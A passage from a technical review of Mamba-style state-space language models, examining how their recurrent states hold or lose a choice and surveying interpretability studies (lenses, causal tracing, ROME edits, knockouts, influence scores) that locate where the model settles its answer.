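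The derivation also covers changing text, if two runs read the same words from some point on. Because Mamba has a finite vocabulary, the first layer's decays have a largest value, which is below 1. The first layer's states in the two runs therefore approach each other, and the later layers' states follow for the same reason as before. Any difference between the two beginnings eventually fades, but an entry with a decay of 0.99999 per token still has 90% of its difference after 10,000 tokens. Over a text of that length, the entry is practically a line attractor, and the fading doesn't affect the model's output.

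### Checking the assumptions

The derivation requires every decay to have a magnitude below 1. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) lists the permitted ranges for many recurrent layers. Most meet this requirement by design, including Negative Mamba, a Mamba variant whose decays can be negative, and Mamba-3, whose decays are complex numbers and can rotate the state. AUSSM, an adaptive unitary state-space model, does not meet it because it rotates its state without shrinking it.

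| Layer | What multiplies a displacement at each token | Effect of repeating one token |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Numbers between 0 and 1 | One fixed point |
| Negative Mamba | Numbers between −1 and 1 | One fixed point |
| Mamba-3 | Complex numbers of size below 1 | One fixed point |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key, $\alpha_t$ elsewhere | One fixed point |
| DeltaNet | $1-\beta_t$ along the key, 1 elsewhere | Content under orthogonal keys stays |
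| AUSSM | Complex numbers of size 1 | Displacements rotate and never fade |

A decay of exactly 1 would let a layer hold a bit indefinitely. Sarrof and colleagues show this with the "flip-flop" task, in which every bit follows an instruction to write, read or ignore. After "read", the bit must equal the one that followed the last "write". They construct a two-layer state-space model that solves the task at any length. The first layer records the latest instruction. After "write", the second layer uses a decay of 0 and replaces its state with the current bit. Otherwise, it uses a decay of 1 and adds nothing to the state, which stays unchanged. This second layer still has no separate attractors. When the decay is 1 and nothing is added, every value is a fixed point, so the layer would keep a stored value of 0.7 just as it would keep a 1.

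Mamba's step size is always positive, so its decay cannot reach 1 in exact arithmetic, but it can round to 1. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a decay above about 0.998 rounds up to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, only decays within about 0.00000003 of 1 round to 1. A model run at lower precision might therefore hold a choice longer than it would in exact arithmetic, although the same rounding also affects what the layer writes to its state.

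The derivation does not cover hybrid models, since attention layers do not follow this recurrence.

### Feeding generated tokens back

The derivation also assumes that the text does not depend on the state. During generation the text does depend on the state, which can let a stack with only one fixed point per token lock in a choice. For example, a model with the update $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$ might generate "yes" whenever the state is positive and "no" whenever it is negative. Reading "yes" adds 0.5 to the state, and reading "no" subtracts 0.5.

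A state of 0.1 leads to "yes", which raises the state to 0.59. This leads to another "yes", and the state climbs towards 5. From −0.1, it falls towards −5. The layer is still affine, but picking a token is an abrupt choice, so the loop through the generated text has two stable points. When the state is 5, a researcher has to replace seven of the model's tokens in a row with "no" to make the state negative. If the text supplied no further evidence either way, a state of 5 would shrink to 0.03 within 50 tokens.

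When the choice persists through this loop, the generated text helps hold it. A researcher can test for this by letting the model write its first few tokens and then replacing its later output with neutral text. If the preference fades at the rate the decays imply, the loop was maintaining it. An unlikely "no" can also start to undo the choice when the model samples tokens at random. The example shows only that lock-in is possible, and how much trained Mamba models depend on it is an empirical question.

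### Overwriting one key at a time

Under DeltaNet's delta rule, a decision stored under one key survives any number of tokens with orthogonal keys, but a single token that reuses the key can replace it, however much earlier evidence supported the decision. In a system that adds up evidence, a decision with much more evidence for it than against it takes many tokens to reverse.

Mamba-2 cannot erase a single association in this way. To replace the verdict, the layer would need to add the difference between the new value and the old one, but its write depends only on the layer's input, not on the old value in its state. The delta rule computes this difference during the update by subtracting what the matrix currently returns for the key.

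In Gated DeltaNet, a stored decision also fades even if nothing overwrites it. If the layer multiplies its whole state by 0.999 at each token, the decision falls to 37% of its value over 1,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues allowed writing strengths $\beta_t$ of up to 2. When $\beta_t$ is above 1, the factor $1-\beta_t$ is negative, so the layer can reverse the sign of the stored value. This is useful for parity, where each 1 in the input flips the answer.

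Keys in a trained model are seldom exactly orthogonal. If two keys of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, overwriting the value under one shifts the value under the other by a tenth of the change. Repeating the same token causes no further shift, because the matrix already returns the new value for its key. But many different tokens with slightly overlapping keys can gradually change a stored verdict, even if they are all unrelated to it. The delta rule cannot restore the verdict, because nothing in the layer specifies which values are valid verdicts.

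### What the Lyapunov theorem covers

Another way to ask what persists is to follow two nearly identical states and see whether they separate. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, did this for a single Mamba layer. They wanted to know whether the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic would build up over a long text. Their measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of a small difference:

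$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \left\lVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \right\rVert$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially. For Mamba, each factor in the product is the diagonal matrix $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, so the product is the exponential of a sum, and the exponent equals an entry of $A$ times the average step size. The exponent cannot be positive because the entries of $A$ are never positive and the step sizes are never negative. With $A = -1$ and an average step size of 0.1, the exponent is −0.1, and a difference shrinks by about 10% per token.

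The theorem rules out exponential growth in the difference between two states, but it does not guarantee forgetting. It allows an exponent of zero, which the flip-flop construction has while it keeps a bit, and two different states then stay apart forever. Halloran and colleagues write in the main text that differences are "exponentially non-increasing", but when they restate the theorem in the appendix they write "exponentially decreasing", which is more than the proof establishes.

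The proof also treats the inputs and step sizes as given. In a stack, a difference in the first layer changes the inputs of the second, so the combined effect can grow for a while even if each layer satisfies the theorem. Suppose a difference in layer 1 shrinks by 10% per token and adds five times its size to layer 2 at each step, while the difference in layer 2 also shrinks by 10%. An initial difference of 1 in layer 1 then produces a difference of about 19 in layer 2 after nine or ten tokens. This falls below 0.02 by token 100, but it could change an answer given at token 10. During generation, even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, after which the two runs have different inputs.

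Halloran and colleagues compared accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Switching to the 16-bit format BF16 changed accuracy by an average of 0.48 percentage points for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. With FP16, another 16-bit format, the averages were 0.10 and 0.13. Mamba therefore seems about as robust to rounding as a transformer. However, two runs can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions, so these numbers do not measure how often individual decisions changed.

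Other conditions guarantee forgetting. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) assign the state an "energy", a quadratic function of its entries. If the layer always loses energy at some minimum rate, apart from what the input supplies, the effect of the initial state fades exponentially for every permitted sequence of gate values. They also derive a condition for "irreversible forgetting". If one energy function works for all gate settings, then once a direction of the state carries no energy, no later token can make that direction affect the output again. Under this condition, a decision that has moved entirely into such a direction is permanently lost, but Zubić and Scaramuzza do not claim that every trained Mamba satisfies it.

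Zubić and Scaramuzza's experiments show that a stable state may guarantee little about the output. They trained a time-series forecaster that contains Mamba with an added penalty for violating their stability criterion. On seven datasets with four forecast lengths each, violations fell by about 92%, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they disturbed the inputs, the penalty improved the internal measures of stability but did not make the forecasts more robust. They note that their criterion applies to Mamba's core recurrence and not to the full network.

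### Holding a choice without correcting it

Rounding, imperfectly learned writes and nearly neutral words constantly add small errors to the state. Separate stable points would remove these errors by pulling the state back. Chung and colleagues prove that an affine recurrence cannot do this if it also preserves the states it has to tell apart.

They give each possible answer $g$ a reference state $c_g$, and consider a sequence of tokens that should leave every answer as it is. The combined effect of the sequence is affine, $F(h) = Ah + b$. If it preserves all reference states, so that $F(c_g) = c_g$, then for any two answers

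$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = F(c_g) - F(c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

The matrix $A$ thus leaves differences between reference states, and all linear combinations of them, unchanged. These combinations form the subspace that separates the answers, so any error within that subspace also stays unchanged through the sequence.

Suppose the state is a single number, with 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and a neutral word has to preserve both values. The only affine map that does so is $F(h) = h$. Under this map, a state that has slipped from 1 to 0.7 stays at 0.7, and the next error adds to the last one. The nonlinear update $\tanh(2h)$ instead moves a state of 0.7 to 0.89 in one step and then towards 0.96 with further steps. An affine layer with a decay of 0.9 shrinks the error from 0.3 to 0.27, but it also shrinks the distance between the two answers from 2 to 1.8, so the error remains just as large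 relative to that distance.

This is a strong result for a single layer because it assumes only that the state update is affine, so it holds however the model is trained. It seems to extend to a stack of layers, since information within the stack flows only upwards. Only the first layer can correct its own state, and the same is true of each higher layer once the layers below it are correct. A later layer can round 0.7 up to 1 when it reads the value, but the stored value stays at 0.7. If the model instead generates the answer as a token, it picks from a finite set and reads its choice back, which can replace a drifting state with a clean one.

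### How long the choice stays readable

A model that cannot correct errors may still work for a long time. Chung and colleagues measure how close it is to failing with the distinguishability ratio

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)}$$

Computing the ratio $R(t)/M(t)$ involves running the model on many sequences, applying its readout to the states, and grouping the results by correct answer. $R(t)$ is the average distance between a result and the centre of its group, and $M(t)$ is the distance between the two closest centres. When the ratio is below ½, a result at the average distance from its own centre is closer to that centre than to any other.

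If errors keep drifting in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to the length of the text. With an average visible drift of $d$ per repetition of the sequence, the ratio reaches ½ after about $M/(2d)$ repetitions. For centres $M = 2$ apart and a drift of $d = 0.01$, this takes about 100 repetitions.

The experiments use tasks in which the correct answer keeps changing as the model reads. In the hardest of the three main tasks, the model tracks the order of three objects as the tokens rearrange them. Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which each network's best run was still at least 90% accurate. The researchers also added a little noise to the state of the one-layer networks at step 20 and measured how much of the resulting error remained 40 to 980 steps later.

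| Network | One layer | Two layers | Injected error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | not learned | not learned | 26% |
| Mamba-3 | not learned | 60 | 94% |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 200 | 47% |
| Gated DeltaNet | not learned | 200 | – |
| RNN with gates set by the token only | 500 | 1,000 | 4 × 10¹¹ times its size |
| RNN with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005% |
| RNN with gates that also depend on the state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

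Only the last two networks in the table have a non-affine update, and they removed almost all of the error. Mamba also reduced the error, but through its general decay, which shrinks the separation between answers as well. The network with token-only gates amplified the error enormously but still passed at 500 tokens, because it also moved the answers further apart. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore not enough to predict that a decision will be lost. One also has to compare how much the error grows with how much the separation grows.

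The ratio, which compares the spread within each group with the distance between groups, tracked failure quite well. Across 107 runs of affine and other networks that learned the task and crossed the threshold, the logarithm of the crossing time correlated with the logarithm of the greatest passing length at $r = 0.87$, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation. However, the ratio crossed the threshold before the network failed. The median ratio at the greatest passing length was 0.97, so accuracy collapsed roughly when the spread within each group equalled the distance between groups. The correlation was about as high for thresholds from 0.5 to 4, but fell to 0.32 for a threshold of 0.25.

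The result also depended on where the researchers measured the ratio. In the raw state, without the readout, every run's ratio exceeded 1 at the first step beyond the training length, so all runs had the same crossing time. Much of the spread in the state evidently did not affect the answer at first. In Negative Mamba and the network with token-only gates, most of the spread initially lay outside the subspace that separates the answers, but close to the point of failure, most of it lay inside.

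Calling this result a prediction slightly overstates it, because Chung and colleagues computed the crossing time from the same trained networks running far beyond their training length. They did not forecast the failure from short texts. They also could not test the formula with $M$ and $d$ directly, because they had no way to recover the drift from a trained model. Results varied a lot between training runs. The two-layer network with token-only gates reached 1,000 tokens in its best run, but its mean over three runs was 467, with a standard deviation of 462.

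Parity is a weak test of correction. Negative Mamba and several delta-rule layers passed it at 1,000 tokens, although they are affine. An affine map can swap the two answers by reflecting the state about their midpoint, so an error changes sign with each 1 in the input instead of accumulating. With only two answers, the margin is also wide. Sentiment also has two answers, so a Mamba classifier might hold its decision much longer than the three-object task suggests. No comparable measurement exists for a large language model reading ordinary text, and Chung and colleagues name language-like tasks as a next step.

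### What Mamba's state keeps of a text

These results concern how a state can hold a choice. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) examined what the states of pretrained Mamba models contain. They ran a frozen Mamba on a passage, then passed its final recurrent states and the contents of its short convolutions to a second Mamba trained to reconstruct the passage. Whatever the second model reproduces must have been in the state. The models had 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the passages were 4 to 256 tokens long.

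The smallest model's score for word overlap between original and copy fell from 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. In news text cut into passages of 256 tokens, its copies left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of the words in names of organisations, compared with 22.7% and 12.3% for the largest model. The smallest model scored 69.7 on web pages, 41.6 on mathematical text and 0.5 on passages of random numbers. It scored 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on versions of the same tweets in Standard American English.

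Hossain and colleagues suspect that rarity in the training data is part of the cause. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred about 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner, such as "the", about 16,000 times. Passages that the model predicted less well also lost more. These results are consistent with training having allocated the state's capacity to common content, but the evidence is correlational, and numbers differ from determiners in other ways too.

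Their test with repeated tokens is relevant to the fixed-point derivation. When a passage consisted of one token repeated many times, the copy contained the right token in more than 90% of cases, but it reproduced the number of repetitions consistently only for passages of four tokens. A stack that approaches a different fixed point for each repeated token would produce this result, because it would retain the token's identity but lose the count. Another possible explanation is that the decoder failed to stop, since it usually continued until it reached the limit of 300 tokens.

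A word missing from the output may still be in the state, because the decoder can also make mistakes. This makes it harder to tell whether early or late words fade first. Hossain and colleagues write that the models omit words at the start of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, as expected from the decays, but in the caption of the corresponding figure they write that later positions have more errors. A decoder that writes from left to right builds on its earlier mistakes, so it could produce more errors later in the passage even from a perfect state.

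A verdict also needs far less room in the state than the text behind it. After a model reads "the company lost 42 million", it may no longer be able to reproduce the number, but a slowly decaying direction of its state may still hold the verdict that the news is bad. Researchers have to measure a trained model mode by mode to find which directions decay slowly enough. If the answer is the number itself, the state has to keep the kind of token that Mamba most often fails to reproduce.

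## At which token and layer does a state-space model settle its answer?

Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 640 combinations of token and layer at which an answer could form. Researchers have searched these combinations by reading a prediction off the residual stream at each layer, and by changing the vector at one position to see whether the output changes. Most of this work concerns facts stored in the model's weights, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

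### Reading a prediction at each layer

The logit lens applies the model's final readout to the residual stream $r^\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$,

$$\text{LogitLens}(r^\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(r^\ell)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. A middle layer may represent the prediction along different directions from the last layer, so the tuned lens first applies a map, $A_\ell r^\ell + b_\ell$. Each layer has its own map, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

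In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied both lenses to Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and to a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4, a predecessor of RWKV-7. They scored each lens by its perplexity on the actual next tokens. A perplexity of 10 means an average uncertainty equal to that of an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

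On average, then, the prediction improves gradually from layer to layer. Individual predictions could still change abruptly, because the average would also be smooth if each prediction jumped at a different layer.

The logit lens is misleading in Mamba's early layers because Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits (tied embeddings). Before the first layer, the residual stream is just the vector $e_x$ of the current token $x$. If we ignore normalisation, the lens gives each token $v$ the score $e_v \cdot e_x$, which tends to be highest for $x$ itself, so the lens predicts that the current token will repeat. Paulo and colleagues found that Mamba's perplexity under the logit lens was much higher than RWKV-4's in the early layers but similar in the later ones. In a small Mamba, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens in the first layers.

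The high early perplexity is therefore a poor measure of how much Mamba has computed by then. The same artefact can make Mamba appear to commit earlier than it does. In "ha ha ha", the next token matches the current one, so the logit lens may give the right answer before the first layer has run.

An answer can also be absent from the lens while related information is already present. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracked the rank of the correct answer in a Mamba-2 model. At layer 3, a classifier could identify the category of a prompt, such as capitals or chemical elements, with 94% accuracy, but the lens returned fragments such as "dust" and "undle". At layer 33, the lens returned "located" and "author", words that fit the category but do not answer the question. The correct answer reached first place for only one prompt, "Two plus two equals four", at layer 31. Correct capitals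 levelled off between third and fifth place. If these ranks include the last layer, where the lens is identical to the model's own prediction, then the model ranked another token first and did not commit to the correct capital.

### How the vectors change with depth

*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do et al., 2025) measured the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at consecutive layers in two transformers, GPT-Neo and Pythia, and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, all with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters. In the transformers, the similarity was about 0.9 or higher for most of the 32 layers and fell to about 0.7 at the end. In Mamba-2, it stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 until layer 51 of 64, then rose to 0.8. In Mamba, it dropped to zero or below at layers 30 and 41 before rising to about 0.6.

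These cosine similarities don't establish that state-space models settle their answers late. They compare whole vectors, while the choice between two answers depends on a single direction, the difference between their readout vectors. How far a layer turns the hidden state therefore doesn't show whether the leading answer changed.

Hoang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the model has to find the relevant document or key–value pair in a long prompt. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the last token's vector which item held the answer. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32 in the transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba-2, and around layer 28 or later in Mamba. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, accuracy dropped between the peak and the last layer by 14.0 percentage points in Mamba, 20.6 in Mamba-2, 15.4 in Pythia and 25.3 in GPT-Neo. Hoang and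 colleagues conclude that the drop is smaller in state-space models, but it was larger in Mamba-2 than in Pythia.

The drop is likely because the last layers have to represent the next token, and the model no longer needs the location of that token's source to do so. A probe for the location and a lens for the answer would therefore point to different layers in the same run, and neither would show which vectors the model uses.

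### Causal tracing on one fact

Causal tracing tests this by intervening. It is a state swap applied to one vector at a time, and it needs three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and gives a high probability to "basketball". In the corrupted run, the researcher replaces the subject with "Pelé", and the model favours "soccer". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher overwrites the residual stream at one token and one layer with the vector from the clean run. The indirect effect measures how much of the probability of "basketball" returns:

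$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the overwrite. The indirect effect is then (0.45 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 0.74. Repeating the overwrite run for every token and layer shows where restoring the vector matters.

In Mamba, a restored vector can influence later tokens only through the short convolutions and recurrent states of higher layers. If the researcher restores the vector after layer 20, the recurrent states of layers 1 to 20 still come from the corrupted prompt. The map therefore shows the depths at which the information has not yet left a token, but not the effect of swapping a recurrent state directly.

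Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, averaged such maps over 400 facts for Mamba-2.8b and compared them with Pythia-2.8b. In both models, restoring the last token of the subject ("Jordan") had a strong effect in the early and middle layers, and restoring the last token of the prompt ("played") had a strong effect in the late layers. In Mamba, restoring the last prompt token had almost no effect up to layer 46, after which the effect jumped to 1 (complete recovery). This shift was sharper than in Pythia.

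In any model, restoring the last token's vector after the last layer restores the whole prediction, so the effect there must be 1. The result is informative because the change happens within a few layers, about three quarters of the way up.

To see which components carry the information, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored a vector and then held one component at its corrupted values. At the last prompt token, holding the output of the state-space part this way considerably reduced recovery in layers 47 to 50. These layers apparently read information about the subject from the recurrent state or the convolution and add it to the residual stream. At the subject's last token, holding a layer's output or either of its two internal paths at corrupted values reduced recovery until about layer 27. The roles of components are more distinct in Pythia, where feed-forward layers matter at the subject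 but not at the end of the prompt, whereas no component of Mamba has a strong effect only at the subject.

The early site cannot be where the model commits to "basketball", because the words that specify the question come after "Jordan". The prompt could still continue with "was born in", which requires a different answer. The vector at "Jordan" can contain facts about the person, and a later token determines which one the model uses. Read-out commitment seems to happen at the last of the words that specify the question, around layers 46 to 50. In a prompt that names the relation before the subject, the model could settle the answer at the subject.

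Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested how well a simple affine map could reproduce the selection. For each relation, such as the sport a person plays, they used five examples to estimate one map from the subject's vector to the answer. The map gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It worked poorly for relations with many possible answers.

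### Do edits at these places change the answer?

If the middle layers at the subject supply the fact, changing their weights should change the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that Meng and colleagues had developed for transformers in 2022. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as an associative memory. The key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token. An optimiser searches for an output vector $v$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as England instead of France for the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president. ROME then adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one such that

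$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v$$

The edit changes the weights permanently, so it applies to every later prompt.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested such edits at every layer on 2,000 facts. An edit succeeded if it made the new answer more probable than the old one, did the same for rephrased prompts, and left answers about similar subjects unchanged. Edits to any of the three main weight matrices in a Mamba layer could meet these conditions over a range of early and middle layers, and editing the output matrix worked best. Edits to the output and gate matrices succeeded less often on rephrased prompts after about layer 43. This agrees with the tracing results, because a fact added to the subject's vector after the layers that move information to later tokens never reaches the end of the prompt.

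The edits show that changing a layer can change the output, which a probe or a lens cannot show. But they succeed at so many layers that they locate the fact only roughly. Hase and colleagues had already shown that, in transformers, the places where tracing finds the strongest effects are not necessarily the best places to edit. The optimiser searches for any vector that forces the new answer, so a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not whether the model normally retrieves it there.

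Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the two sites come from reading text in order. A left-to-right model can't recognise the subject until its end, so any such architecture might use that position. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in left-to-right transformers and in masked diffusion models, which complicates this explanation because the latter learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. Reading order may still explain part of the pattern, since the early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, and one of them, Dream, was initialised from the left-to-right model Qwen and could have inherited the pattern.

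### Cutting the link between two tokens

Tracing finds places that matter but not the route between them. Transformers have an obvious test for the route, called attention knockout, in which the researcher sets the attention weight from one token to another to zero. Mamba has no attention weights, but the unrolled recurrence of the previous section provides a substitute, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf showed in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024). The output of a state-space layer at token $t$ is

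$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} M_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad M_{t,s} = C_t\,(A_t \cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s$$

The numbers $M_{t,s}$ form an implicit attention matrix. Each is the weight of the layer's input at token $s$ in its output at token $t$. Unlike ordinary attention weights, they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut links by setting single entries of this matrix to zero. In the earlier example "superb but slow", the final state of 0.2 included a contribution of 0.9 from "superb". Cutting the link from "superb" to "slow" changes the layer's output at "slow" from 0.2 to −0.7. The output at "but" stays the same, and any later token would still receive the contribution from "superb".

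Sen Sharma and colleagues had considered such precise cuts difficult because the short convolution and its nonlinearity mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. They instead hid a token from every later position by replacing its input to the convolution and recurrence with an average vector. They tested this on 700 facts, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Hiding the subject reduced the probability of the answer most in the earliest layers, where the model combines the tokens of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Hiding the words that specify the relation reduced that probability by up to 50% in the early-to-middle layers.

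Endy and colleagues cut only the links that lead directly into the last token, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison predicted correctly. The models included Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 in several sizes, and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that behaved much like Mamba.

| Link cut into the last token | Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
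|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Large loss in late-middle layers | Large loss in late-middle layers | Large loss in late-middle layers |
| From the relation words | Loss in later layers, then a rise | Loss in later layers, then a rise | Loss in very early layers, shrinking with depth |
| From the last token itself | Loss in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| From the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear loss |

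Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer families of transformers, also depended on the link from the subject in the late-middle layers. The route from subject to answer is the best-supported result here, because separate groups found it by cutting links in different ways and it fits the tracing results. In the same 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, Hoang and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens begin to resemble each other from about layer 40. This could reflect the same transfer, but no one has tested the connection.

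The relation words mattered in the early-to-middle layers in one experiment but only in later layers in the other, possibly because the experiments blocked different connections. Hiding a word from all later tokens also stops the relation words from combining with each other, while cutting only the direct link to the last token still lets them combine. Both results would follow if the model first assembled the relation from its words and passed it to the last token in later layers.

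When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain this rise. Taken at face value, it means that the answer is already available before these layers, and that something they pass through the recurrence lowers its probability. But the test used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it cannot show whether the cut favours correct answers or would raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer just as much.

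They also tested which channels of the layer carry the subject's information. They ranked the channels by how slowly their weights let the state decay, then cut the links from the subject in only the slowest third or only the fastest third. Cutting the links in the slowest third reduced the probability of the answer about as much as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect. This is consistent with a slowly decaying part of the state carrying the subject forward. However, the ranking uses only the fixed weights, and the actual decay also depends on the step size at each token.

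A knockout leaves the short convolutions untouched. A convolution of the usual width, four, combines the current token with the three before it. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", "Music" is three words before "by", so if each word is one token, the convolution can carry information from the subject to the last token without using the recurrent state. The large losses show that the convolutions cannot replace the recurrent route, but the knockout cannot measure how much they contribute. Knocking out nine layers at a time also makes the location less precise. Nine layers are 37.5% of the total in the smallest models, where Endy and colleagues recommend smaller groups. With smaller groups the overall pattern remained, but the losses were smaller and came in short bursts.

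### When the answer is in the prompt

A fact about Michael Jordan is in the weights before the model reads anything. In other tasks the model has to store the answer while reading, and then one can ask at which token it links the answer to the question. A standard test is associative recall. The model reads pairs of a key and a value, followed by one of the keys again:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

A state-space model could link the key C to the value 3 when it reads 3, or it could wait until the second C and then search its state. A transformer typically uses induction, which takes two layers. The first layer copies information about C to the position of 3, so the vector there encodes that C came before 3. The second layer uses this information to find 3 when C appears again.

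Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of seven architectures on prompts with 32 key-value pairs. They then replaced the key in the prompt to remove the information needed for the answer, and restored the original vector at one position at the input of the second layer. If restoring the vector at the value's position brings the answer back, the first layer had linked the pair there. If only restoring it at the final query works, the first layer had completed the retrieval. The table gives the largest models' probability of the correct answer, in per cent. Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and linear attention, a recurrent form of attention without the softmax.

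| Model | Original prompt | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

By this test, Mamba and DeltaNet do the whole computation in one layer. No information about the pair appears between layers until the last token, so Mamba might form the link only then.

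Arora and colleagues also tested the short convolution inside Mamba's layers. Models with a convolution width of at least 2 learned the task, while those with a width of 1 or no convolution failed almost completely, so Mamba needs some access to the previous token. The researchers then restored the convolution's output before it entered the recurrence. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, restoring it at the key that follows the pair recovered the answer. In the example, the first layer's convolution gathers C and 3 at F, and the recurrence then stores them. The remaining model linked the pair at the value, in its second layer.

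In these models, Mamba forms the link just after the pair and carries it in the first layer's recurrent state until the query. Restoring vectors between layers missed this because the recurrent state doesn't appear in the residual stream until a token reads it out. Causal tracing on facts also restored vectors between layers, so it could miss information in the recurrent state for the same reason. No corresponding test inside the layer exists for DeltaNet, so it is unclear where that model forms the link.

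Where the model links the pair also depends on details of the architecture. A convolution of width 2 at F does not cover C, so a model with that width presumably has to combine the pair at the value. For a second task, Arora and colleagues generated symbol sequences with a hidden tree structure, in which related symbols need not be next to each other. An English parallel is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to connect "John" with "chicken" across another word. The largest Mamba without convolutions gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly higher than Based at 92.2%. On this task, restoring the value's position recovered most of the performance, so this Mamba had learned induction over two layers, as transformers do.

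All these models were small and trained only on artificial sequences. They show that one architecture can form a link at different tokens and in different layers while its accuracy stays high, but they do not establish which of these solutions a large Mamba uses for ordinary text.

### A score computed from the recurrence

Restoring or cutting vectors requires a separate run for each position. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, examined a cheaper alternative, the Influence Score, which uses the decays and the writing and reading vectors from a single run. In control theory, a system is controllable if inputs can steer its state to any target, and observable if one can infer its state from its outputs. The score combines these ideas. With the recurrence as written above, the score of token $k$ in one layer is

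$$I_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \left\lVert C_j\,(A_j \cdots A_{k+1})\,B_k \right\rVert$$

The score for token $k$ is the sum of the sizes of the implicit attention weights from that token to itself and to every later token. A single backward pass over the text computes the scores for all tokens.

Summing over all later outputs makes the score a poor measure of each token's effect on the final answer. In the "superb but slow" example, with the same decays and every writing and reading vector set to 1, the scores are 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.35 for "superb", 1.5 for "but" and 1 for "slow". Their effects on the last output are in the reverse order, at 0.45, 0.5 and 1. The sum favours early tokens because more outputs follow them. The published algorithm also uses the writing vector before the step size scales it, so a token that barely changes the layer's state can still receive a high score.

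Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three Mamba models. The average score in the last third of the layers was 6.3 to 11.4 times the average in the first third. They take this as evidence that most of the computation happens in the later layers. In Mamba-2.8b, however, edits at the subject stopped generalising after about layer 43, although the average score was highest in the last third. A high score in a late layer therefore does not mean that an intervention there can still change the answer.

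Their results on position are contradictory. They report a strong bias towards recent tokens, because prompts with the important information at the end had higher average scores than prompts with it at the beginning (282 compared with 254 in one model). But they also found that prompt tokens scored higher than the generated tokens that followed. The prompts they compared contained different words, and a prompt's average does not show which of its tokens scored highest.

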